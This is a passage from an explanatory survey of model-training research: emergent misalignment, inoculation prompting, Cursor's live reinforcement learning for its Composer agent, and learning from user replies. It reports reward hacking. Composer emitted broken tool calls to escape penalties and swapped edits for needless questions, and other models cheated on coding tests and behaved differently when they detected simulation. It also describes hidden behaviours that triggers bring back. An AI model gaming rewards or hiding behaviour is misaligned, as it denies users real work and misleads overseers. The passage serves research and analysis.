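In the main experiment, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and three tests got significantly worse. Training on health alone raised the score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks from 0.136 to 0.400. The score on the misalignment test from Betley and colleagues rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which wasn't statistically significant.

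In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. On ten representative tests, this model was no better than the baseline, while the model rewarded for the traits was significantly better on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what was rewarded, and including conversations about difficult situations wasn't enough by itself.

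The trained model was also harder to corrupt. When both models were prompted to play a bad medical adviser, its average health score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, while the baseline's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The trained model also resisted later training on harmful medical advice better than a model from before reinforcement learning. This second result may not be due to the traits, because any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

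The improvement came with a rise in refusals, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where refusing is often right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. In 10,000 everyday conversations, that would mean 120 more refusals. But refusals don't explain the whole improvement. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which neither model refused, the trained model was still better on 19 of 20 tests.

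The study's main limit is that it doesn't establish how different the tests were from the training. A test of cheating on code and a conversation about medical honesty have different subjects, but both may reward a general tendency not to deceive. The researchers include such a shared tendency in their hypothesis, but their evidence for it is mixed. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of 0.107, only slightly above chance. The gain was also smaller on tests built from real user traffic. OpenAI ran all the tests on its own models, and many of the tests are internal, so outsiders can't repeat them.

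### Inoculation prompting

Developers may want a model to learn one thing from its training examples without learning the rest. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. In the two-character example, the instruction has the same effect as a user's request for insecure code, because it gives a reason for the behaviour other than the assistant's character.

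In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters also used both when it answered unrelated questions asked in English. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered those questions in English, though still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect. The Spanish instruction also made the model learn capitals somewhat less well, although the researchers wanted to keep that trait. This side effect did not appear in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

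The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code examples used in training. When prompted without that line, the trained model still wrote insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers. The same line also helped in a case where training on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, had made a model misaligned.

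The researchers' explanation is that training changes a model most when the examples are surprising. An instruction that makes an example unsurprising leaves less error for training to correct, so the model's general behaviour changes less. To test this, the researchers first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to later training examples in Spanish then made the model less likely to speak Spanish when that instruction was absent. A similar test with an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals, showed a weaker effect.

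Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on four other faults in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment they trained a model entirely on code that cheated by passing the visible test but failing others. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often after training than before. It presumably learned Python from the examples without learning to cheat.

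They also found that an instruction can be chosen before training by testing how well it brings out the fault in the original model. Instructions that do this better tend to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure this. A fifth case failed because the original model didn't follow instructions. Wording also matters a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, telling the model to "respond" as if the user's solution was right worked much less well than telling it to "behave" that way.

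Inoculation often leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model, where the training instruction can trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. In earlier work, this dataset had led a model to identify as Hitler when a question used the dataset's answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions of the model did so in no more than 1%. Adding the instruction again after training raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the behaviour back.

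The original control for insecure code had a similar problem. In that control, users asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class. The model had seemed safe because the standard questions don't mention classes.

Training on the model's own outputs reduces this effect but doesn't reliably remove it. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, restoring the exact instruction made 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers misaligned after it was trained on its own outputs, compared with 21.6% after it was trained on another model's. This matters for real products because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own outputs.

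Similarity seems to determine which prompts bring the behaviour back, as it does for spillover from single edits. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers produce hidden states close to those of the original instruction, and that this closeness predicts a trigger's strength better than similar wording does. Even a made-up token doesn't fully contain the behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the model often still gave misaligned answers when the token was replaced with English synonyms or when the model was told that the token didn't apply. As a possible remedy, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests training the inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the instruction is present.

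The Nerdy prompt could have worked like an inoculation, since OpenAI gave the reward only when the prompt was present. But the prompt asked for playful language and didn't mention creatures. If Tan and colleagues' explanation is right, goblins would still have been surprising, so training would have made them more likely in general. This is speculative, because their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward in reinforcement learning.

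### Two readings of broad generalisation

One reading of these results is that training generalises too broadly and developers should limit how far its effects spread. OpenAI wanted a playful personality for the users who chose it, but goblins also began appearing in responses to other users. A company that fine-tuned a model on careless car advice could end up with one that recommends crime. Neither would happen if training affected only the setting it was meant for.

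Broad generalisation can also be seen as the only way a correction can reach cases that nobody listed. The 120 secure programs that realigned GPT-4o contained nothing about Nazis or bank robbery, and the health conversations that reduced cheating on code contained no code. A method that limited each correction to the setting it was trained in would have needed separate examples for each of these cases.

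For changes to the weights, the second reading is mostly right, though "only" is too strong. A model can work out the consequences of a rule in its input without any change to its weights, and a developer can generate training documents that spell out many of them. Those documents don't cover every consequence, however, since false facts learned from English documents also carried over to answers in Korean.

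The same training can generalise both too far and not far enough. GPT-4o praised Nazis after it was trained to write insecure code, and after corrective training on health advice it still wrote more insecure code than it should have. Training spreads to whatever the model represents as similar to the training examples, which may differ from what the correction implies. This is useful for a trait such as honesty, which should apply almost everywhere, but not for a refund window that applies to this year's tickets and not to last year's.

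Inoculation prompting gives developers some control over which trained behaviours spread to other settings, provided they can describe the unwanted part before training. The airline's examples of refusals on day 20 contain a new rule and, probably, a curt tone. If each example began with "The refund window is 14 days", the refusals would no longer be surprising, and the assistant might retain little of the new rule once that line was removed. An instruction to be curt would be better because it would explain the tone and leave the rule to be learned. The airline would then have to test the assistant's tone in conversations that resemble the refusals, because a customer who writes "keep it short" might bring the curtness back.

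## Cursor's coding model, retrained on user behaviour every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has released new checkpoints of a deployed model called Composer as often as every five hours. Composer is a coding agent that searches code, edits files and runs commands to complete tasks that programmers describe. Cursor calls its method real-time reinforcement learning, because the reward comes from what programmers do with Composer's work.

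### The five-hour loop

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. A data pipeline reduces billions of tokens of these interactions to reward signals.
3. A training program calculates a change to all the weights that should raise the reward, and applies it.
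4. The new checkpoint goes through release checks, including CursorBench, the company's own set of coding tasks.
5. If the results show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

Cursor also trains its models on simulated coding sessions. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite closely, but simulating how the programmer behaves is much harder. Real-time training avoids that problem by using the behaviour of real programmers.

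Training on user behaviour can't replace the simulations, though. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains that people won't use a bad model, so they won't generate any feedback for it. Composer therefore has to be good before user feedback can improve it. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and then had further pretraining on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Staff watched for unwanted habits during the simulated training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes added rewards to counter them.

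CursorBench takes its tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. A tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task pairs a real request with a solution the engineers kept. But Jain (2026) acknowledges in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that tests on live traffic catch declines that these fixed tests miss, such as code that looks correct to a grader but is worse to work with. So some faults can reach users before anyone at Cursor detects them.

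### Behaviour in place of ratings

Cursor looks mainly at what users do after the agent responds, rather than at explicit ratings such as a thumbs-up. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures for comparing versions of the company's agent. The "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's code that remains in the user's files after fixed intervals. For the second measure, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether they were satisfied. Someone who moves on to the next feature probably was, and someone who pastes in an error report probably wasn't. They don't say whether Composer's reward uses the same measures, and Cassano says only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad".

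Behaviour has some advantages over ratings. Nearly every user supplies it, including those who never leave ratings, and flattery is less likely to make a programmer keep broken code than to win a good rating. But behaviour is easy to misread. A programmer may delete good code because the plan changed, or keep bad code because nobody has tested it yet.

### Tab and the need for fresh data

Cursor first used the technique on Tab, a much smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

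0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so training favours making no suggestion when acceptance is less likely than that. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions users would have rejected.

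To improve the average reward J, the training program has to estimate how J changes as each weight changes. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives that slope:

∇J = average of R(s, a) × ∇log π(a | s)

- s is the situation, such as the code on the screen.
- a is the model's action, and R(s, a) is its reward.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action.
- ∇ means the slope with respect to the weights.

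The average must be over actions drawn from the model being trained. After one update, the recorded actions come from an older model, so the formula no longer gives the right slope for the new one. Cursor gets new on-policy data by deploying the new checkpoint and recording what happens. For Tab, this takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

Suppose an agent asks a clarifying question in 2% of sessions, always when the request is ambiguous, and users respond well. If Cursor trained on that data repeatedly, questions might rise to 15% of sessions, including many where the request was already clear. Fresh data would include users' annoyed replies to the unnecessary questions, which the old data lacks. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on stale data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Avoiding this is a separate benefit from the reduced forgetting that Shenfeld and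 colleagues found with on-policy training.

Composer's loop also needs large batches, because each user reaction is weak evidence of the quality of the model's work. If users are satisfied with about half of all responses, and one way of responding raises that by one percentage point, distinguishing the difference from chance takes about 20,000 responses of each kind (at two standard errors). Detecting a difference of a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many.

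Simulations make this easier because methods such as GRPO can compare 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, while a real request produces only one. A careless solution to an easy task may then score higher than a good solution to a hard one, and only many sessions will average out the difference. Cassano calls the live method "pretty inefficient", since expensive processors sit idle while Cursor collects data for the next step.

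### The reported results

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting where Cursor chooses the model for the user. The last column lists another possible cause of each result.

| Measure | Change | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the code | +2.28% | Composer attempts fewer risky edits |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | Unhappy users give up without replying |
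| Latency | −10.3% | Composer does less work per request |

Cursor reported these figures itself, without error bars, sample sizes or the length of the test. Suppose 10% of follow-ups were dissatisfied before the update, and the 3.13% decline is relative to that rate. The decline would be about 2.3 standard errors with 100,000 follow-ups in each group, which is unlikely to be chance, but only 0.7 with 10,000, which could easily be chance. Cursor has enough users for a large test, so the improvements may well be real, but readers can't confirm that from the reported figures.

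The figure for persistent edits also depends on which edits Composer attempts. Suppose it makes 60 safe edits, of which 90% persist, and 40 risky ones, of which 50% persist, so that 74% persist overall. If Composer skips half of the risky edits, the figure rises to 80%, although its code is no better and users keep ten fewer edits. Composer did start avoiding risky edits at one stage, and Jackson and colleagues don't report its editing rate alongside the test results.

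### Two ways to avoid a penalty

The first fault involved tool calls, the commands that let Composer read files or use the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures never received a negative reward.

A simple reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure shows how this can happen. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. An example with a broken call is discarded, which has the same effect as a reward of zero. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely and broken calls more likely. Tab's reward is also zero when it makes no suggestion, but that was intentional, because staying silent is often the best choice for a model that interrupts people as they type. A programmer who has asked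 Composer to do something, however, gets no benefit from a broken call.

The reward didn't penalize failing to do the task. Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the simple version, a broken call would now earn −1, so a genuine attempt at −0.6 would score higher. The account has no explanation of how anyone noticed the problem.

In the second case, Composer replaced risky edits with clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. This fault is harder to define, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Each question could be reasonable even though Composer asked far too many. The reward didn't penalize unnecessary questions, and Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to avoid edits from ever reversing. If Cursor hadn't intervened,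 the editing rate would have fallen steeply.

Staff noticed this problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. The account doesn't include details of the change. One option would be a small penalty for each question. With the same +1 and −1 for edits and a penalty of 0.1, Composer would earn more reward on average by editing whenever its chance of success was above 45%. Somebody would still have to decide how bad an unnecessary question is compared with a bad edit.

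The release checks might not have stopped the second fault even if staff had known about it. Jackson and colleagues describe checking whether a new checkpoint is worse than the previous one. If each checkpoint made 1% fewer edits than the last, the difference could go unnoticed every time, but with a release every five hours the editing rate would fall by about 29% in a week. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed one from a month earlier would reveal this decline. *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions tests for ambiguous requests and for questions where the agent should avoid editing, but a model that never edited anything could pass the tests that reward avoiding edits.

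### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores data, but they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempt to exploit the reward "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps the company improve its training.

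Simulations can contain shortcuts that real work doesn't. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an AI agent removed a feature from a program and the model had to rebuild it. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code from it. A programmer who wants a new feature has no deleted copy for the model to find. Cassano also says that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently there.

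But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. It didn't in either of their examples. Broken tool calls and needless questions may have annoyed users, but the reward left out the first and didn't penalise the second. In the second case, the bug report came from employees watching the editing rate. Cursor also found the cache file trick through monitoring, so cheating in simulation can leave evidence beyond a high score too.

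The harm also has to appear before the feedback is collected. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose a shortcut raises satisfaction in the first hour from 80% to 82%, but 5% of the programs that use it lose data a month later. A reward based on the first hour would reflect the two-point gain but not the lost data, so each new checkpoint would be more likely to take the shortcut. The airline's assistant would have the same problem if it learned from customers' behaviour. If it wrongly tells a customer that a ticket is refundable on day 20, the customer says thank you and leaves, and discovers the mistake only when they claim the refund.

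If Cursor waited longer before scoring an edit, the data would no longer be on-policy. At five hours per checkpoint, a result that arrives after 30 days would come from a model 144 versions old. Cursor could still use slow results as a separate check to decide whether to halt the loop or restore an old checkpoint.

Rare faults are also hard to detect because they make up so little of the data. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100,000. When it does occur, it is one example among many, and unless the reward measures severity, a deleted database may count no more than a badly named variable. More users would produce more examples of the fault, but its share of the average would stay the same.

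The loop also has no direct way to detect contradictions between checkpoints. A programmer who works on one project for 40 hours over a week could use as many as 34 versions of Composer. One version might make functions stop the program when there is a problem, and the next might make them return an error code. If the programmer kept both edits, both would earn a good reward even though the code would be inconsistent. The conflict would affect the reward only if someone noticed it and reacted. CursorBench wouldn't reveal it either, because Jain notes that its tasks end within a single session.

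Cursor has dealt with a related problem for users who switch between different companies' models mid-conversation. Heule and Katz say the software tells the new model that it is taking over from another. They don't mention doing this for successive checkpoints of Composer. A more direct test would give two checkpoints related parts of one project and score whether the results fit together.

### Targeted feedback and later models

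Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*. Its training included a more precise kind of correction, which Cursor calls targeted textual feedback. A session can include hundreds of tool calls, and one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. The new method corrects that call separately:

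1. A short hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, goes into the model's input just before the mistake.
2. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. These probabilities serve as the teacher.
3. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards the teacher's, for that turn only.

The ordinary reward for the whole session still applies. The method resembles the self-distillation of Shenfeld and colleagues, but uses a hint instead of an expert's example answer. Cursor used it for coding style and communication as well as tool calls. It gives the model much more information than a single score, but a person or program must find the mistake and write a suitable hint. Training on one turn can also affect the model's behaviour on dissimilar turns. Cursor describes the method as part of the main training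 run and doesn't mention using it in the live loop.

The retraining cycle may have to slow down. As agents take on longer tasks, users may return only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, since it will concern a finished piece of work. Cassano says Cursor was shortening the cycle while it looked for stable settings and would later have to lengthen it.

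In July 2026, Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, a larger model trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including programmers' interactions with agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* doesn't mention real-time training. It does report that an old copy of Cursor's own code was accidentally included in the training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. The benchmark is therefore less informative as a release check for this model, which may have already seen the answers. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, as Cursor (2026) announced in *Cursor is now a part of SpaceX*. It renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

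## Learning from what users say in reply

Cursor learns mainly from what programmers do with Composer's code. In a written reply, a user can also explain what was wrong with an answer. If a customer writes "I asked for the date, not the number of days", the assistant can usually correct itself, but only for the rest of that conversation. To make the correction last, a developer has to turn the reply into a training signal, decide whether to trust it, and decide how many other conversations it should affect.

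### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model's own understanding of a reply to correct its earlier answer. Their method is a version of self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced. It works like this:

1. The model answers a user, and the user replies.
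2. A program shows the model the same conversation again, with the reply added to the request and an instruction to use it as guidance.
3. The model doesn't write a new answer. The program goes through the old one and records how probable the model finds each token with the reply in view and without it.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the reply raised its probability, and less likely if the reply lowered it.

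The score for token i is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

Here x is the conversation before the answer, yᵢ is the token, o is the user's reply, and π is the probability the model gives. On average, training on these scores moves the model's ordinary probabilities towards those it gives when the reply is included in its input. This is close to the self-distillation of Shenfeld and colleagues, with the user's reply in place of the expert's example.

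In one example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The table shows the calculation with invented probabilities.

| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
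| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The comma receives most of the penalty because that is where the answer went beyond what the user wanted. After the comma, the rest of the sentence is almost as likely as before. If training made the model match the informed version exactly, it would add the comma 5% of the time instead of 60%, even without seeing a complaint. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward would give all five tokens the same negative score, including the correct "YES".

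Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises a hidden reward that represents what the user wants. One assumption is that the model combines the user's reply with its earlier probabilities by Bayes' rule. People say "I said YES or NO only" after long answers, so the complaint is evidence that the answer was long, and applying the rule literally could make long answers more probable. SDPO avoids this because the added instruction makes the model treat the complaint as guidance for answering again. The method therefore depends on how well the model interprets replies.

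### Results on real conversations

The researchers trained four models, with 4 to 8 billion weights each, on about 14,000 real conversations between users and older OpenAI models. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a collection of conversations selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell by 1.2 points.

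Ordinary fine-tuning on the same logged answers lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. This is unsurprising, since some of the answers came from weaker models and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Fine-tuning imitates even the bad answers, which SDPO can make less likely. SDPO also worked, though less well, on unfiltered conversations, where Qwen3-8B reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts.

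Replies unrelated to the answer had little effect. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the scores were close to zero throughout. But some changes of subject gave slightly positive scores, so a user who moves on without noticing a mistake may weakly reinforce it.

In a separate test, a simulated user wanted short, casual answers that a beginner could follow. After 50 replies, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. When a simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 replies, the model quickly adapted. This is useful when a model has one user, but in a shared model one person's preference would change everyone's answers. In another of the paper's examples, the words "Hey" and "Quick" in an email draft get strongly negative scores after the user asks for a formal rewrite, though the casual tone was a mistake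 only if the original request called for formality.

### Splitting a reply by how widely it applies

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to limit each part of a reply to the situations it concerns. Their system, SLIFT, first has the original model split the reply into separate points. The model then compares each point with the original request and gives it one of three labels:

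- Fix means that every fully valid answer to the request must satisfy the point. It should change the model's default behaviour.
- Spec, short for specialisation, means that the point is compatible with the request but a valid answer could do without it. It should lead to a conditional change.
- Null means that the point is vague, irrelevant, in conflict with the request, or a separate request. It leads to no update.

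Suppose a customer asks the airline's assistant whether a standard ticket bought 20 days ago is refundable, and requests an answer of at most 40 words. The assistant says yes, in 90 words. The customer replies: "The refund window is 14 days now, so no. I also asked for 40 words. It would help to see the last refund date. And can I bring a cello?"

| Point | Label | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
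| The window is 14 days | Fix | An answer with the old window is wrong | Change the default answer |
| At most 40 words | Fix | The request set this limit | Keep to stated limits by default |
| Show the last refund date | Spec | Useful, but the customer hadn't asked for it | Add the date where it fits |
| Can I bring a cello? | Null | It is a new question | None |

SLIFT trains two LoRA adapters. The Generalist learns from the Fix points, using a version of SDPO in which the teacher sees only those points instead of the whole reply. A second term keeps the Generalist close to the original model. For each token of the logged answer, training minimises

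D(p‖p_H) + 0.5 D(p‖p_B)

where D is KL divergence, p is the Generalist's probabilities, p_H is the original model's with the Fix points in view, and p_B is the original model's without them.

Like other KL penalties, the second term also weakens the intended correction. Suppose the original model's answer on the refund is "yes" 90% of the time without the Fix points and 10% of the time with them. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the sum is smallest when the Generalist's answer is still "yes" about 32% of the time.

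The Specialist sees a request and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or gives brief instructions for improving it, which the Generalist follows once. During training, the original model uses the Spec points to write the response the Specialist should give. The original model may recommend a change only if something in the request or the answer makes the change relevant. The Specialist might therefore tell the Generalist to add the last refund date when another customer asks about a deadline, but it should keep an answer about seats unchanged.

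SLIFT decides how widely a correction applies, but it has no separate step for checking whether the correction is true. In the airline example, the model that labels "the window is 14 days" still has weights that favour 30 days, and it is given only the request and that point, not the airline's policy. If another customer claimed that the window was now 60 days, the model would have no policy to check that claim against either.

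### What SLIFT achieved

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on simulated feedback from the MemoryBench benchmark, and separately on 15,000 examples of real feedback from the WildFB dataset. The first column of scores shows the average on new MemoryBench tasks, and the others show results after training on the real feedback.

| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.17 | 82.55 | 44.51 |
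| SDPO | 49.56 | 79.82 | 41.76 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.88 | 84.40 | 47.02 |
| SLIFT | 55.85 | 86.44 | 47.68 |

SLIFT also did best on all three measures with a 14-billion-parameter model. But SDPO scored below the untrained model on the real feedback, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had reported gains for it with Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues trained on a different selection of conversations and put the changes in a LoRA adapter, so they didn't exactly repeat the earlier experiment. Their result suggests that SDPO's gains depend on the data and the training set-up.

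The researchers then tested the larger model with parts of SLIFT removed. Training one adapter on both Fix and Spec points lowered the MemoryBench average from 53.22 to 51.05, which supports keeping conditional changes out of the default. The biggest loss came from training the Specialist only on answers that needed a change, which lowered its IFEval score from 69.71 to 57.63, well below the untrained model's 65.92. This was presumably because it kept trying to improve answers that already met the instructions.

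Real replies were much less informative than simulated ones. Another language model judged 97.0% of the simulated first replies, but only 50.4% of the real ones, to be relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and what to change. In the real data, the original Qwen3-8B labelled only 19.4% of the separate points as Fix. A developer who tests a method on simulated users could therefore expect too much from real ones.

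The labels contain mistakes too. The judging model checked 500 real points labelled Fix and rated 84.4% of the labels correct. It classified 44 of the other points as Spec. Labelling a Spec point as Fix turns one user's preference into everyone's default. No people checked the labels in this audit, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

### A year of learning from polite customers

SLIFT and SDPO ran for only a few rounds of training. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a small model that updated itself every night, using 127 simulated runs, called lives, that lasted from 14 days to a year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it fine-tuned a LoRA adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes.

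Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where a model with 0.6 billion weights had to find and buy what a shopper wanted. It began with a score of about 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of test tasks. The first experiment compared these judges over 14 days:

| Judge | What it used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated shopper's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
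| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model and the shopper | The same, plus the shopper's words | 23.1 |
| None | No training | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work learned quickly, then lost most of what they had gained. In a year-long version, those that also received the shopper's feedback peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, were back at 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Changing the adapter's design didn't prevent the decline.

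Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model, the judge, which reads the shopper's reaction and doesn't change during a life. The first version worked reasonably well with shoppers who reacted plainly. In the next experiment, the shoppers behaved more like real people, and some thanked the assistant when giving up. The second version of the judge scored some of these thanks as successes. One shopper who had asked for loafers and received nothing wrote that it was "perfectly fine" and thanked the assistant for trying, and the judge gave the attempt the top score.

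In three of the five lives with this judge, the model learned from one to three such failures on the first night, and its score then collapsed to between 0 and 3. The other two reached 55 and 57. The collapsed models had stopped buying anything, so nearly every later attempt also failed, and because shoppers replied politely, the models kept learning from these failures. Failures made up at least 96% of what these three models learned from.

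The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8%. It also recognised fewer genuine acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

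The four surviving lives then declined to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60. Only 2–10% of their lessons were failures, but they learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the model judged by true outcomes. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but other lives had held their gains for two weeks with even fewer. To test this explanation, Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

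Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since every model starts at about the same level. Of 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or below. None of the other 13 collapsed this way.

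The results may not carry over to large commercial models. The models tested had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, all the users were simulated, and the study has one author. Most conditions had three to five lives. In WebShop, the models mostly learned to finish a purchase, not to choose better products. The models could also retry under every judge except the true outcome, and the extra training data from those retries could explain part of the difference.

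### What the customer couldn't see

The WebShop shoppers knew whether they had received the right product. Kongsilp also tested the third judge on τ²-Bench, where a simulated customer sees the conversation but not the booking database. In one case, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said "That is all I needed."

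The judge read the customers' thanks correctly, but the customers were mistaken about the result. Of the conversations the judge accepted as lessons, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the models with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23% to 4%. On airline tasks, it fell from 25% to 2%.

When a model of the same size was trained only on true successes, its overall score still fell, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. There were only three lives per condition, so the cause remains uncertain.

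A user's reaction contains no information that the user lacked. If customers are equally likely to thank the agent whether it succeeds or fails, then by Bayes' rule their thanks don't change the odds that it succeeded, even if a more perceptive judge interprets them.

A user's thanks can even be evidence that the agent failed. Before any training, the judge labelled replies as clear approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, but after 6% of completed airline tasks and 30% of failed ones. If an agent succeeds a quarter of the time, approval would raise the chance that it had succeeded to about 74% in retail, but lower it to about 6% for the airline. These figures are rough because there were only 34 approvals. Some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, which users seldom thank it for, and this is probably one reason for the difference.

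SDPO and SLIFT have the same limit, since they also start from the user's reply. Hostile users can submit feedback too, and a training method may not be able to tell it from honest feedback. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and using verified outcomes where they exist. The airline's customers can judge whether an explanation was clear or too long, so their replies are useful for that. The airline has to check its own policy and booking records to determine whether a refund on day 20 was correct.

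## Leaving the weights fixed and storing corrections as text

In Kongsilp's simulated shop, one false lesson on the first night could ruin a model. A developer could have restored the previous day's weights, but that would also have discarded the night's good lessons. If each lesson had been stored as a line of text, the developer could have deleted only the false one.

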